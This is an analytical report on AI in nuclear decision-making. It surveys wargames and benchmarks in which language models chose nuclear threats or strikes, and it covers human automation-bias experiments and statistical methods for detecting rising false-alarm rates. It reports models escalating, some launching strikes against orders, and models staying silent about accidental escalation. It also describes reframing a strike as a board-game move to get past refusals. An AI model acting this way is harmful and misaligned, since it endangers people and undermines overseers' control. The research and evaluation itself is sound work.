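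The American commitment has lasted through one change of government. In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, the head of US Strategic Command repeated the 2022 wording to Congress almost exactly. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that a year later the command's new head described AI as "now integral" to its mission because it helps to analyse vast amounts of data. Such analysis informs a president's decision. If the next nuclear posture review drops "informing" and promises human control only over "executing" the decision, the change will be public and will probably be better evidence of American practice than another joint statement would be.

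## Wargames in which AI models make the decisions

Outsiders cannot watch a military staff consult an AI model during a nuclear crisis, but they can test similar models in wargames, which are simulated conflicts in which people or AI models make the decisions. Since 2024, several research groups have given those decisions to large language models, the kind of text-producing AI behind ChatGPT. Results vary so much that in 2026 the same model launched nuclear weapons almost every time in one test and almost never in another.

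### The 2024 studies

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models in a wargame with eight fictional countries. In each run, one model played all eight countries for 14 turns. Each turn, it chose every country's actions from a list of 27 that ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers ran each model ten times from a calm start, ten times after an invasion and ten times after a cyberattack. They did not tell the models that the world was simulated.

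GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose a nuclear attack. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, nuclear attacks made up between 0.1% and 0.2% of all actions. The eight countries run by GPT-3.5 took nearly 600 actions in each simulation, so even from the calm start they averaged 1.2 nuclear attacks per simulation.

The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, had not gone through the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear. Its stated reason for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues stress that companies do not release such models as products, but worry that users can strip the safety training from models that are. They call their work a proof of concept and acknowledge that different instructions could have made the models more or less aggressive.

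*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared AI models with people, which Rivera's experiment had not done. In its wargame, 214 national security specialists in 48 teams advised an American president during a crisis with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams in the same game, which had two rounds and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the specialists did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9, so the newer models were no closer to human behaviour. The models were also not uniformly more aggressive than the specialists. In the first round, all three were more likely than the specialists to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI weapon pick targets.

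The simulated teams were poor substitutes for people in other ways. Their members rarely disagreed, and describing every player as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference. Longer simulated discussions led to more aggressive choices. When the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation.

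### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action. Both sides moved at the same time, and neither had to do what it had announced. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. At nuclear levels, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would push the chosen action one to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was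 unintended.

The table gives the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of the 21 games, and the level of a strategic threat in 76%. The first figure somewhat overstates how often nuclear weapons were used, because Payne's scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited nuclear strike. A model that only made the threat still counts as having passed the level of tactical use. Payne mentions three strategic threats that came before any nuclear use. If all three came from games in which neither side later used a nuclear weapon,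 nuclear use occurred in 17 games, or 81%.

The figures also combine deliberate and accidental escalation. Gemini chose strategic nuclear war once, and GPT-5.2 never did. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in another, but accidents turned both into strategic nuclear war.

In Payne's wargames, nuclear attacks rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 18% of moves at or above the level of tactical nuclear use according to the paper's main text, or 14% (4 of 28) according to an appendix.

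### Deadlines and concessions

Nine games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit, and twelve had one of 12 to 20 turns. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the wins were:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

With so few games, chance alone would produce a reversal as large as GPT-5.2's about 6% of the time. The change in its behaviour is stronger evidence. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight with one, a gap that chance would produce only about 0.3% of the time if the games were independent. Its opponents had come to predict restraint. Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of bluffing and predicted a conventional attack for the turn when the nuclear strikes came.

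The deadline may not be the cause, though, because the games with deadlines also had more desperate stories. In one, both sides were told that whoever hesitated faced annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, all options had to be considered when the alternative was the regime's destruction. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's. Running the same story with and without a deadline would isolate the deadline's effect.

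Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from symbolic gestures to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action the models chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which they picked 45 times, or about 7% of the time. When they de-escalated, they only reduced the level of violence.

Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may make surrender harder to learn than escalation. The rules offer a simpler explanation. A side that conceded would lose territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much, and several of the stories included a warning that backing down would bring further defeats. People playing by the same rules might also have refused to concede, but Payne had no human players to compare with the models.

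The accidents, which occurred in 18 of the 21 games, may be more instructive. The instructions suggested that models consider telling the other side when an escalation was unintended, but none ever did, and opponents treated accidents as deliberate. Staying silent may have been a good strategy in a game that rewards intimidation. But the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their coded messages in 1976 to prevent this kind of misreading, and a model that advised a government to stay silent would undermine that agreement.

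### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) replaced long games with single questions that could be repeated thousands of times. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and 25 each about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons, and stopping other states from acquiring them. The researchers varied the wording and the country making the decision, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 responses.

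The escalation questions offered five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. The combined share of answers for the two nuclear options ranged from 8% to 23%.

| Model | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Escalation prompts on which all five runs agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% |
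| Qwen3-235B | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% |

Nearly all the nuclear answers were threats. Gemini was the model most likely to choose nuclear use and also the most likely to choose no escalation, so ranking the models from cautious to aggressive would be misleading. Behaviour in a crisis also did not predict behaviour elsewhere. Claude was among the models that escalated least forcefully, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. When asked whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 99% of the time.

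Across all models, all five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of escalation prompts. A fairly consistent model could produce a similar figure, since one that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would give five identical answers only about 44% of the time (0.85^5). More seriously, on 24% of prompts the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek the share was 42%. An adviser who asked such a model only once would not know that asking again might produce a very different answer.

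The share of nuclear answers depended heavily on which country the model played. Averaged over the models, it was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. For GLM, it was 55% for North Korea and 13% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since some states do plan to threaten nuclear use early. But if American planners used a model to play North Korea in an exercise, they could not tell from these results whether it was reproducing North Korean strategy or a stereotype.

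Adding sentences to the prompt had smaller effects. In one version, the prompt said that the state's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This increased the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models.

Fixed options may force models into answers they would not otherwise give. To check this, the researchers repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" added and asked models that chose it to propose an alternative. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and in 28 of 72 answers on the other subjects. Most alternatives resembled a listed option with conditions attached, and only one had a nuclear element. The fixed options therefore seem adequate for escalation but less adequate for arms control, where models rejected them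 in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time they did.

### How much the prompt matters

In the most extreme of the 2026 tests, launching nuclear weapons carried no risk. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) told nine models that they were advising a nuclear-armed country against a rival that could not retaliate. A launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt mentioned neither civilians nor ethics. Touchent framed the decision as a board game move because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

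The language of the prompt changed some models' answers. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the 30 Japanese runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate fell from 53% in English to 13% in Japanese. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language.

In a follow-up test, Touchent added a single instruction to Claude's English prompt, telling it to write out all its reasoning in English, and the launch rate rose from 40% to 93%. When the instruction told Claude to write its reasoning in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%.

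Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, and that models learn this association in training. Claude referred to moral consequences more often when reasoning in Japanese, but no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki, so the explanation remains a guess. A test in one language, with one set of instructions, cannot establish how a model will behave in another language or under different instructions, and Jensen and colleagues used only English prompts.

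### Why the results do not form a trend

GPT-4 never used nuclear weapons in 2024, and models reached the level of nuclear use in nearly all of Payne's games in 2026. GPT-5.2's results in three of the 2026 tests show why this difference is not good evidence that models are becoming much more dangerous.

| Test | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues, escalation questions | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers |
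| Payne, no deadline | 1 of 6 games, at the level of tactical use or higher |
| Payne, with a deadline | 8 of 8 games, at the level of tactical use or higher |
| Touchent, all scenarios and languages | 93% to 100% of runs |

The tests gave the same model different options, rewards and stories. They also calculated percentages differently. Rivera's are shares of all actions, Jensen's of answers, and Payne's of games. A model could therefore look restrained in one study and reckless in another without behaving any differently. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices, so if each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, 47% of games would include at least one (1 − 0.98^31).

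Comparing models within one study is more reliable than comparing them across studies, but the results are mixed. GPT-4 escalated less than GPT-3.5 in Rivera's simulations, but in Lamparth's it behaved less like the human specialists than GPT-3.5 did. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes a 2025 experiment with 12 later models, in which stronger reasoning did not reduce the danger and some models launched nuclear strikes against orders. These results are a reason not to assume that more capable models will be more careful, but they do not establish that models are getting worse.

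A test that could reveal a trend would put the same questions to each new generation of models, perhaps once a year. Jensen and colleagues already repeat their questions, shuffle the options and publish their materials, so their benchmark is the best starting point. It would need several additions:

- **Secret scenarios.** Developers may train future models on the published questions, so testers should keep some of them private.
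- **More runs.** If a model chooses a nuclear option one time in five, five runs will miss it 33% of the time and twenty runs about 1% of the time.
- **One change at a time.** Testers should vary the deadline, the language and the acting country separately, while keeping the story the same.
- **An old model in every round.** If its results change, the test has changed. Models with downloadable weights, such as Llama 4, suit this best because testers can keep a copy.
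- **Separate counts.** Threats, deliberate nuclear use and accidents should each have their own total.
- **A human comparison group.** Specialists should answer the same questions, and some should answer them twice.

The human comparison group would be the most expensive part. Jensen and colleagues left one out because experts disagree so sharply that the study would have needed answers from a wide range of people. But without one, nobody can tell whether a 15% rate of nuclear threats is high, or whether people would be any more consistent than the models.

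The benchmark could probably detect a shift of five percentage points between model generations, since its estimates of the significant wording effects have margins of error of roughly two or three points. It would still lag behind the technology. Payne described GPT-5.2 as OpenAI's latest model in February 2026, and it was still the OpenAI model in the benchmark when the runs ended in October.

### Advice, not launch decisions

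There is no public evidence that any state lets a language model decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and Payne writes that nobody proposes it. The results therefore concern the quality of the advice that models might give. How that advice would affect the risk of war depends on whether officials would follow it, which experiments with human decision-makers address. Taken alone, a high rate of nuclear use in a game is weak evidence about whether AI stabilizes or destabilizes deterrence overall. An aggressive model that no government consults could produce such a rate, as could rules that reward aggression.

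The main reason to take these results seriously is the models' unreliability, more than their aggression. Militaries already use these models near such decisions, as American forces used Claude within Maven during the war with Iran. If a model's recommendation changes when someone asks again, adds a sentence or switches language, the official who receives it has no good way to know how much to trust it. This is a problem even if the simulated crisis was unrealistic. A reassuring test can also mislead whoever approves a model. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 could be restrained in one setting and launch nuclear strikes in another.

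Payne's games are also relevant to Peters's proposal to use AI to predict an adversary's response. Claude's and GPT-5.2's forecasts were usually fairly close, but GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents, and 11% of its forecasts fell far below what the opponent did. Such errors matter most in a nuclear crisis, where a single surprise can be decisive. However, the models were predicting other models, and they might predict governments more or less accurately.

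Simulated wargames could also help states prevent accidental escalation. Lamparth and colleagues point out that they are much cheaper than games with human players, so states could use them to test more ways of avoiding it. The models would have to behave enough like people, and in Lamparth and colleagues' own study they did so only partly.

Jensen and colleagues add that a model inside a working military system, with its own instructions, documents and tools, may behave differently from the public version. They recommend testing each system as its users have set it up. Outsiders cannot run such tests, but a defence ministry could run a published test on its own system and release the aggregate results.

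## Experiments and exercises with human decision-makers

Most proposals for AI in nuclear command leave the decision to a person, so the technology would affect the risk of war mainly by changing what that person sees, believes or threatens. Experiments with people can measure this influence, unlike games between AI models. Researchers have tested whether a threat works better when a machine would carry it out, what players do when an enemy might disable their nuclear forces, and how often people accept wrong advice from an algorithm.

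### Threats that a machine would carry out

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against the invaders. Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision, while others read that an AI system would launch automatically once Russia's early-warning system detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Everyone read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

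The researchers ran the experiment three times. After the first run, they cut the sentences about who would make the final decision, which made the two threats more alike. The table shows how answers about the automated threat differed from answers about the one under Putin's control.

| Respondents | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying it | Perceived risk of an accidental launch |
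|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 Members of Parliament, 2024 | No significant difference | 9 points lower | No significant difference |

The MPs put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at about 39% in both cases, yet were more willing to back down when facing the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when they could not bargain with the decision-maker, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters. The survey cannot separate these explanations, and the nine-point difference amounts to only about ten people in a sample of 117.

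Automating the nuclear threat also had less effect on MPs than making it explicit. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear use. On a seven-point scale, replacing this warning with an explicit nuclear threat raised the MPs' opposition to defying Putin by 0.39 points, and automating the threat raised it by another 0.18. A leader could therefore get most of the combined effect by making an explicit threat, without giving up control.

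Automating launch decisions might make nuclear threats more credible. These threats are hard to believe because carrying one out against a state that can retaliate would be close to suicide. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve. A computer with launch authority has a similar effect, because it does not take the consequences into account unless someone programs it to.

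Automatic retaliation could strengthen deterrence because an attacker would gain nothing by killing the other side's leaders. The Soviet Perimeter system was based on this reasoning. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, note that two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, want the United States to build its own version. But the experiment tested a threat meant to protect a conquest, and automation seemed to help there too. Even a state that has no doubts about its ability to retaliate could therefore be tempted to automate in order to intimidate others.

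A threat that deters more often can still make nuclear war more likely. In a hypothetical crisis, a rival has a 10% chance of crossing a red line, and the leader who drew it has a 20% chance of launching nuclear weapons if that happens. The chance of nuclear use is 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%. Suppose automation reduces the chance of crossing to 6% but raises the chance of a launch after a crossing to 90%. The chance of nuclear use rises to 0.06 × 0.90 = 5.4%, not counting false alarms. Automation would have to reduce the chance of crossing to about 2.2% to keep the chance of nuclear use at 2%.

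The experiments found a much smaller effect. In the first experiment, between 42% and 47% of respondents supported defying Putin, depending on the version they read. A government might decide differently from the public, but these results suggest that automation would add some fear without reliably preventing the clash. If the clash occurred in the Estonian scenario, a radar error could start a nuclear war.

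Real governments would also lack the confirmation that respondents received. A state could falsely claim to have automated its weapons, or automate them and not be believed. It might stage a demonstration to convince a rival, and outsiders might notice it.

### Players who might lose control of their weapons

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested cyberweapons, not AI, in wargames that lasted about three hours, long enough for players to argue over a plan. The 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a state in a territorial dispute with a nuclear-armed neighbour. Some teams had a cyberweapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons, some learned that the neighbour had one to use against them, and others faced both conditions or neither. The teams first faced a limited crisis, then a full invasion.

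| Team could disable the rival's weapons | Rival could disable the team's weapons | Raised nuclear alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons after the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 41% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 38% | 11% |
| No | Yes | 28% | 0% |
| No | No | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. If the four groups were about equal in size, roughly nine teams used them in the second, and all of them had the cyberweapon. Chance alone would produce a result this lopsided less than 1% of the time.

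In these games, the side that thought it could disarm its rival was more dangerous than the vulnerable side, whereas pessimists about AI tracking worry mostly about the side whose missiles might be found. Many players on teams that had only the vulnerability said it made them more restrained, some because they doubted their own weapons would work. If AI tracking has a similar effect, observers should watch the state that owns the technology at least as closely as the state it threatens. The comparison is loose because a cyberweapon that blocks a launch order leaves the missiles intact and may stop working at any time.

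Vulnerable teams did create a danger that would develop more slowly. To make sure they could retaliate, many gave launch authority to lower-level commanders or planned to automate the launch. One team planned to let commanders retaliate for a successful cyberattack on its command system, even without a nuclear strike, and to tell its rival about this policy. The players had come up with much the same kind of threat that Schwartz and Horowitz later tested, and some expected it to deter their rivals.

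Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyberweapon stronger than any real one is likely to be, because real command systems have backups. No opposing team reacted to the players' moves, and only 16% of the players described themselves as nuclear experts. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts of what a cabinet would do. The differences between groups are more trustworthy because the researchers assigned the conditions at random.

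### Accepting and rejecting advice

Laboratory work on automation bias has mostly used simpler tasks. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

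After advice from an AI, people who knew least about the technology changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident and that more knowledge corrects this. But these figures include every change of answer, even from wrong to right. Participants also did little better than chance in five practice rounds, averaging 2.65 correct answers when guessing would give 2.5, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

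In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants who were similar in age and education. After adjusting for skill, background in AI and other differences, they estimated that in the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice, cadets accepted wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public.

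This is encouraging, and military training may be part of the reason, although the study cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and they got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. Statistical adjustment may not remove such a large difference in skill. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so a reassuring label could also lead officers to accept mistakes.

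People can also reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups did so in about 45% of rounds, but this probably overstates their distrust. The cadets' figure covers 516 rounds, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519). It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer, so the cadet had nothing to change.

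Trusting software too little can also be deadly. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down. A warning officer could similarly override software that had correctly dismissed an alarm.

Players reacted mainly with distrust in an exercise that dealt directly with nuclear command. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes the tabletop exercise, a discussion-based crisis game run by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Players advised a national leader in a crisis among four fictional countries. AI took on more of the work as the rounds progressed, from merging sensor data to supporting decisions and choosing targets. In one round, an adversary attacked the decision-support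 system.

The players in Wehsener and colleagues' exercise trusted human sources more than machines and worried that an enemy had corrupted the data. Some wanted to move money from AI research to conventional forces and nuclear delivery systems. Others pointed out that people may overrate human intelligence sources too. Wehsener and colleagues did not measure the gap in trust, and they think the results would have been very different without the AI researchers in the room, who knew what to ask. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* notes that the exercise was not specifically experimental and calls for games that test how AI influences real people making hard decisions.

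This distrust might fade with daily use. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. An officer whose warning software has made no mistakes for a year may be much less sceptical than a player who first used it that morning. But experience could also make officers better judges of the software, as a speaker in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) expects. A single experiment cannot show whether trust is rising or falling.

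### What armed forces disclose about exercises

Military exercises involve the officers, equipment and procedures that would be used in a war, so their records could be better evidence than any survey, but little of this material is public. US Strategic Command and NATO announce their regular nuclear exercises, Global Thunder and Steadfast Noon. The announcements typically cover dates, places and aircraft, and do not give the share of false warnings that officers believed.

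The military has been more open about AI in conventional operations. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people and performed comparably to a targeting cell in the Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff. These figures measure speed and staffing, but not how often the 20 people caught a wrong recommendation.

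Governments have good reasons to classify the rest. An enemy that knew which false signals officers accept could imitate those signals, and one that knew how long officers take to decide could time an attack to leave them too little time. Even full disclosure might not help much, because organizers often change the scenario from one exercise to the next. A rise in errors could mean only that this year's exercise was harder.

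### A planted false warning

The most useful repeated measurement would test serving warning officers on false warnings that the organizers planted. Half of the officers, chosen at random, would see the sensor data with AI advice, and the other half would see the data alone. To interpret the result, the organizers would need to record both how many false warnings each group accepted and how long each decision took.

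| | Officers with AI decide faster | Officers with AI take as long or longer |
|---|---|---|
| They accept fewer false warnings | The software makes errors easier to spot | Officers use the time to check |
| They accept more false warnings | Officers are probably skipping checks | The software's errors convince even careful officers |

A test of how often officers accept false warnings from AI software should also include simulated real attacks, because otherwise an officer who dismissed every warning would get a perfect score. Officers should first work with the software for weeks while it is nearly always right, since the danger is an error from a system they have learned to trust. Roughly 200 planted false warnings in each group would usually be enough to distinguish a 10% acceptance rate from a 20% one, though more would be needed if each officer judged many of them. Repeating the test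 every year at the same difficulty would show whether officers' trust was growing faster than the software's reliability.

No test can reproduce the fear of a real attack, but both groups would share that limitation, so the difference between their scores should be more reliable than either score alone. That difference could still understate the real effect if, as Shanahan expects, automation bias is worst under time pressure, so organizers should vary the deadline. Planting false warnings on live displays without telling anyone would be more realistic, but it could cause another false alarm like the one in November 1979, so the test needs to run on a separate system.

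Defence ministries could publish the acceptance rates and keep the scenarios and decision times secret. Researchers outside government could run a simpler version with retired officers or other specialists, such as those who took part in Lamparth and colleagues' wargame.

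## How quickly each indicator would reveal a problem

If new AI software doubled the number of false missile warnings next January, outsiders might learn of it within months, after decades or never. The delay depends on publication lag, which is the time between an event and the public learning of it, and accumulation time, which is how long it takes for enough events to occur that analysts can tell a real change from chance. An indicator gives early warning only if both are short, but events frequent enough to accumulate quickly tend to be minor ones that governments never disclose.

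### How long past incidents stayed secret

| Incident | How the public learned of it | Publication lag |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD false alarm, November 9, 1979 | Press reports by November 11 | Two days |
| NORAD false alarm, May 28, 1980 | A declassified memo posted in March 2012 | Nearly 32 years |
| NORAD false alarms, June 3 and 6, 1980 | Press reports the same month | Days |
| Petrov's false alarm, September 26, 1983 | A Soviet general's memoirs, in 1998 by the usual account | About 15 years |
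| Norwegian rocket, January 25, 1995 | News reports | About a week |
| Misidentified Chinese ship, spring 2026 | CNN, September 18, 2026 | Three to six months |

The lag for the ship is a range because Lillis and Cohen date the false report only to "this spring". These lags are probably shorter than typical because the table cannot include incidents that are still secret.

False alarms seem to become public sooner when they set off visible military activity. In November 1979, fighters and the president's command aircraft took off. But in May 1980 the false missiles vanished from the screen after six seconds and nobody moved any forces, and Petrov's alarm stayed inside a bunker. Tension may also encourage secrecy. The Cuban Missile Crisis was the most dangerous time of all, and the National Security Archive notes that false warnings during it, some involving NORAD, remained virtually unknown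 for many years.

Early reports can also get the most important details wrong. In 1979, sources told The New York Times that the warning had not been urgent enough to justify telling top officials. But according to the National Security Archive, Brzezinski had received a phone call about it, which the former CIA director Robert Gates described in a memoir 17 years later. When the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter on November 14, he was especially worried by the reports that American leaders had not been told.

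AI's role in an incident is the detail most likely to come out late. The public knew about the bombing of the school in Minab within days, but officials did not tell Bloomberg until September that overreliance on AI was among the causes.

Long lags also make recent years look safer than they were. Suppose one near miss happens every year, and half become public within a year while the other half take 20 years. A list compiled in 2026 would contain every near miss from before 2006 but only about half of those since, so the danger would appear to have halved. Analysts can avoid this by counting, for every period, only the incidents that became public within a year. This would exclude Petrov's alarm from the 1983 count, but it would make the comparison with 2026 fair.

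### How long it takes to tell a change from chance

The arithmetic starts from the Poisson process that Barrett and colleagues use for false alarms, in which events arrive independently at a constant average rate. Let λ be the baseline number of events per year, and suppose that the true rate is now *r* times as high. After *n* events in *t* years, the likelihood ratio in favour of the new rate over the old one is

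*K* = *r*^*n* × e^(−(*r* − 1)λ*t*)

For a doubling, each event multiplies *K* by two, while the passage of time steadily lowers it. If the rate really has changed, *n* will average *r*λ*t*. Putting that into the equation and taking logarithms gives

ln *K* = λ*t*(*r* ln *r* − *r* + 1)

so evidence of strength *K* builds up in about

*t* = ln *K* / [λ(*r* ln *r* − *r* + 1)] years.

A ratio of 20 takes an observer from even odds to 95% confidence that the rate has changed. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.00. If the rate doubles, the expression in round brackets is 2 × 0.693 − 2 + 1 = 0.386, so the time is about 7.8/λ years. If the rate halves, the expression is 0.153, and the time is about 19.5/λ years.

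| True change in the rate | Baseline of 78 events a year | One a year | One a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 11 days | 2.3 years | 23 years |
| Doubles | 5 weeks | 8 years | 78 years |
| Rises by half | 4 months | 28 years | 277 years |
| Falls by half | 3 months | 20 years | 195 years |
| Falls to zero | 2 weeks | 3 years | 30 years |

NORAD held 78 possible-threat conferences in 1979, and its threat assessment conferences averaged a little under one a year from 1977 to 1983. Nobody knows how often near misses occur between nuclear states, so the rate of one a decade is only illustrative.

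Detecting that a tool has halved errors takes two and a half times as long as detecting that a tool has doubled them, because fewer errors leave fewer events to count. If officials have no proof of benefit after two months, the tool may still be reducing errors.

Small changes take a long time to detect. Even with 78 events a year, detecting a 10% rise would take nearly eight years. Detecting a doubling takes about 16 events in a period when the old rate would have produced eight. The times given by the formula are only typical, and in about half of cases the observer would need to wait longer to reach a ratio of 20.

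Some indicators are shares, not rates, but similar reasoning works for them. Suppose that rival governments used to talk directly after 75% of serious incidents and now do so after 50%. Each incident then adds on average

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.25) ≈ 0.144

to ln *K*, so an observer needs 3.00/0.144, or about 21 incidents. At one serious incident a year, that takes 21 years.

### Why a fast signal can still mislead

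NORAD's counts show that the formula can quickly produce a high likelihood ratio from an increase unrelated to AI. At the 1979 rate, there would have been 39 possible-threat conferences in the first half of 1980, but there were 69. The likelihood ratio for a doubled rate over an unchanged one is then 2^69 × e^(−39), or about 6,800. It would have passed 20 after roughly two months.

The rate almost certainly rose, but modern AI could not have been the reason. Marsh attributed the increase to other changes, such as more Soviet missile tests. The *K* of 6,800 therefore measures the evidence for a higher rate, not the evidence that AI is harmful. The likelihood ratio for AI being harmful depends on how well the observer can rule out other causes, and it may stay close to 1 however many events accumulate.

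Clustered alarms can exaggerate the evidence, because the formula treats every event as independent. In 1980, one faulty chip caused three false alarms within ten days. Against a baseline of one alarm a year, three independent alarms in ten days would give a ratio of about 7.8 in favour of a doubling, but counting them as one fault gives only 1.9. Software could make this worse, because every command post running the same version may make the same mistake. If alarms usually came in threes, 78 a year would amount to 26 independent faults, and detecting a doubling would take about fifteen weeks instead of five.

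The formula also assumes the observer knows the baseline. In the seven years for which NORAD's figures are published, the annual number of possible-threat conferences ranged from 43 to 255, so the result depends heavily on which year the observer treats as normal. The baseline for intelligence errors is also changing. Schuler describes a January 2026 strategy to make the American military an "AI-first" force, with AI in everything from campaign planning to strikes. As the number of AI-assisted reports grows, analysts would have to apply the formula to errors per thousand reports rather than total errors.

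Watching many indicators at once also creates false signals. If nothing has changed, the ratio for any one indicator has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. With ten independent indicators, the chance that at least one will reach it can be as high as 40% (1 − 0.95^10), so a single bad reading among the ten justifies little more than a closer look.

### When a war could come first

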